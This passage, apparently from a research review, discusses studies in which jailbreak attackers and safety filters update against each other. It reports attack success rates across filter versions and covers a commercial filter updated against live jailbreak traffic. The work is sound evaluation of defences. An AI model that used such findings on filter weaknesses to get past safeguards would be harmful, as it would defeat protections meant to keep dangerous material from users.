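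*FORK* (2026) comes closer to measuring what attackers gain, because its attackers read every refusal before trying again. The attacker and the filter took turns updating, four times each. The researchers then ran every version of the attacker against every version of the filter, with up to five attempts per task. Averaged over all versions of the attacker, the attack success rate was 51.0% against the original filter, 36.5% after its first update and 32.7% after its second. The last two updates did not reduce the rate further, and it stayed between 32.7% and 37.5%. The filter's early updates also raised the share of legitimate tasks the system completed while under attack from 58.1% to 64.1%.

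Each time the attacker updated in response to a new filter, its success rate against that filter rose slightly, from 35.9% to 37.5% against the first updated filter, from 31.2% to 35.9% against the second, and from 37.5% to 39.1% against the third. These gains are much smaller than the 18-point drop produced by the filter's first two updates, so in this test quick repairs hindered the attacker far more than they helped it learn. But the test used only 65 tasks, so a gain of 1.6 points is about one extra success. The newest attacker also wasn't always the strongest. The third version did best against the original filter and its first two updates, while the second did best against the third update. Some of what an attacker learned from one filter evidently didn't carry over to the next.

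The numbers also don't measure how much of the attacker's gain came from seeing the repairs. An attacker with the same extra training but no view of the filter's latest decisions might have improved too. A study could separate the effect of seeing the repairs from the effect of extra training by giving one group of attackers the updated filter's responses and another group only the old filter's responses.

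Evidence from a working service would be more persuasive. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) follows a commercial filter through six rounds of updates. A system monitors live traffic for new kinds of jailbreak and for harmful subjects the filter doesn't cover, and starts an update when it confirms one. According to the study, a filter can score well on the usual benchmarks and still fail against newer threats, because most of those benchmarks never change. Users of a live service can see the filter's decisions and adjust, but the traffic alone doesn't show whether they invented a new jailbreak because of the last update or would have found it anyway. A backtest like Facebook's could help to find out, but the developer would have to keep some users on the old filter, with a known gap in its protection against dangerous material.
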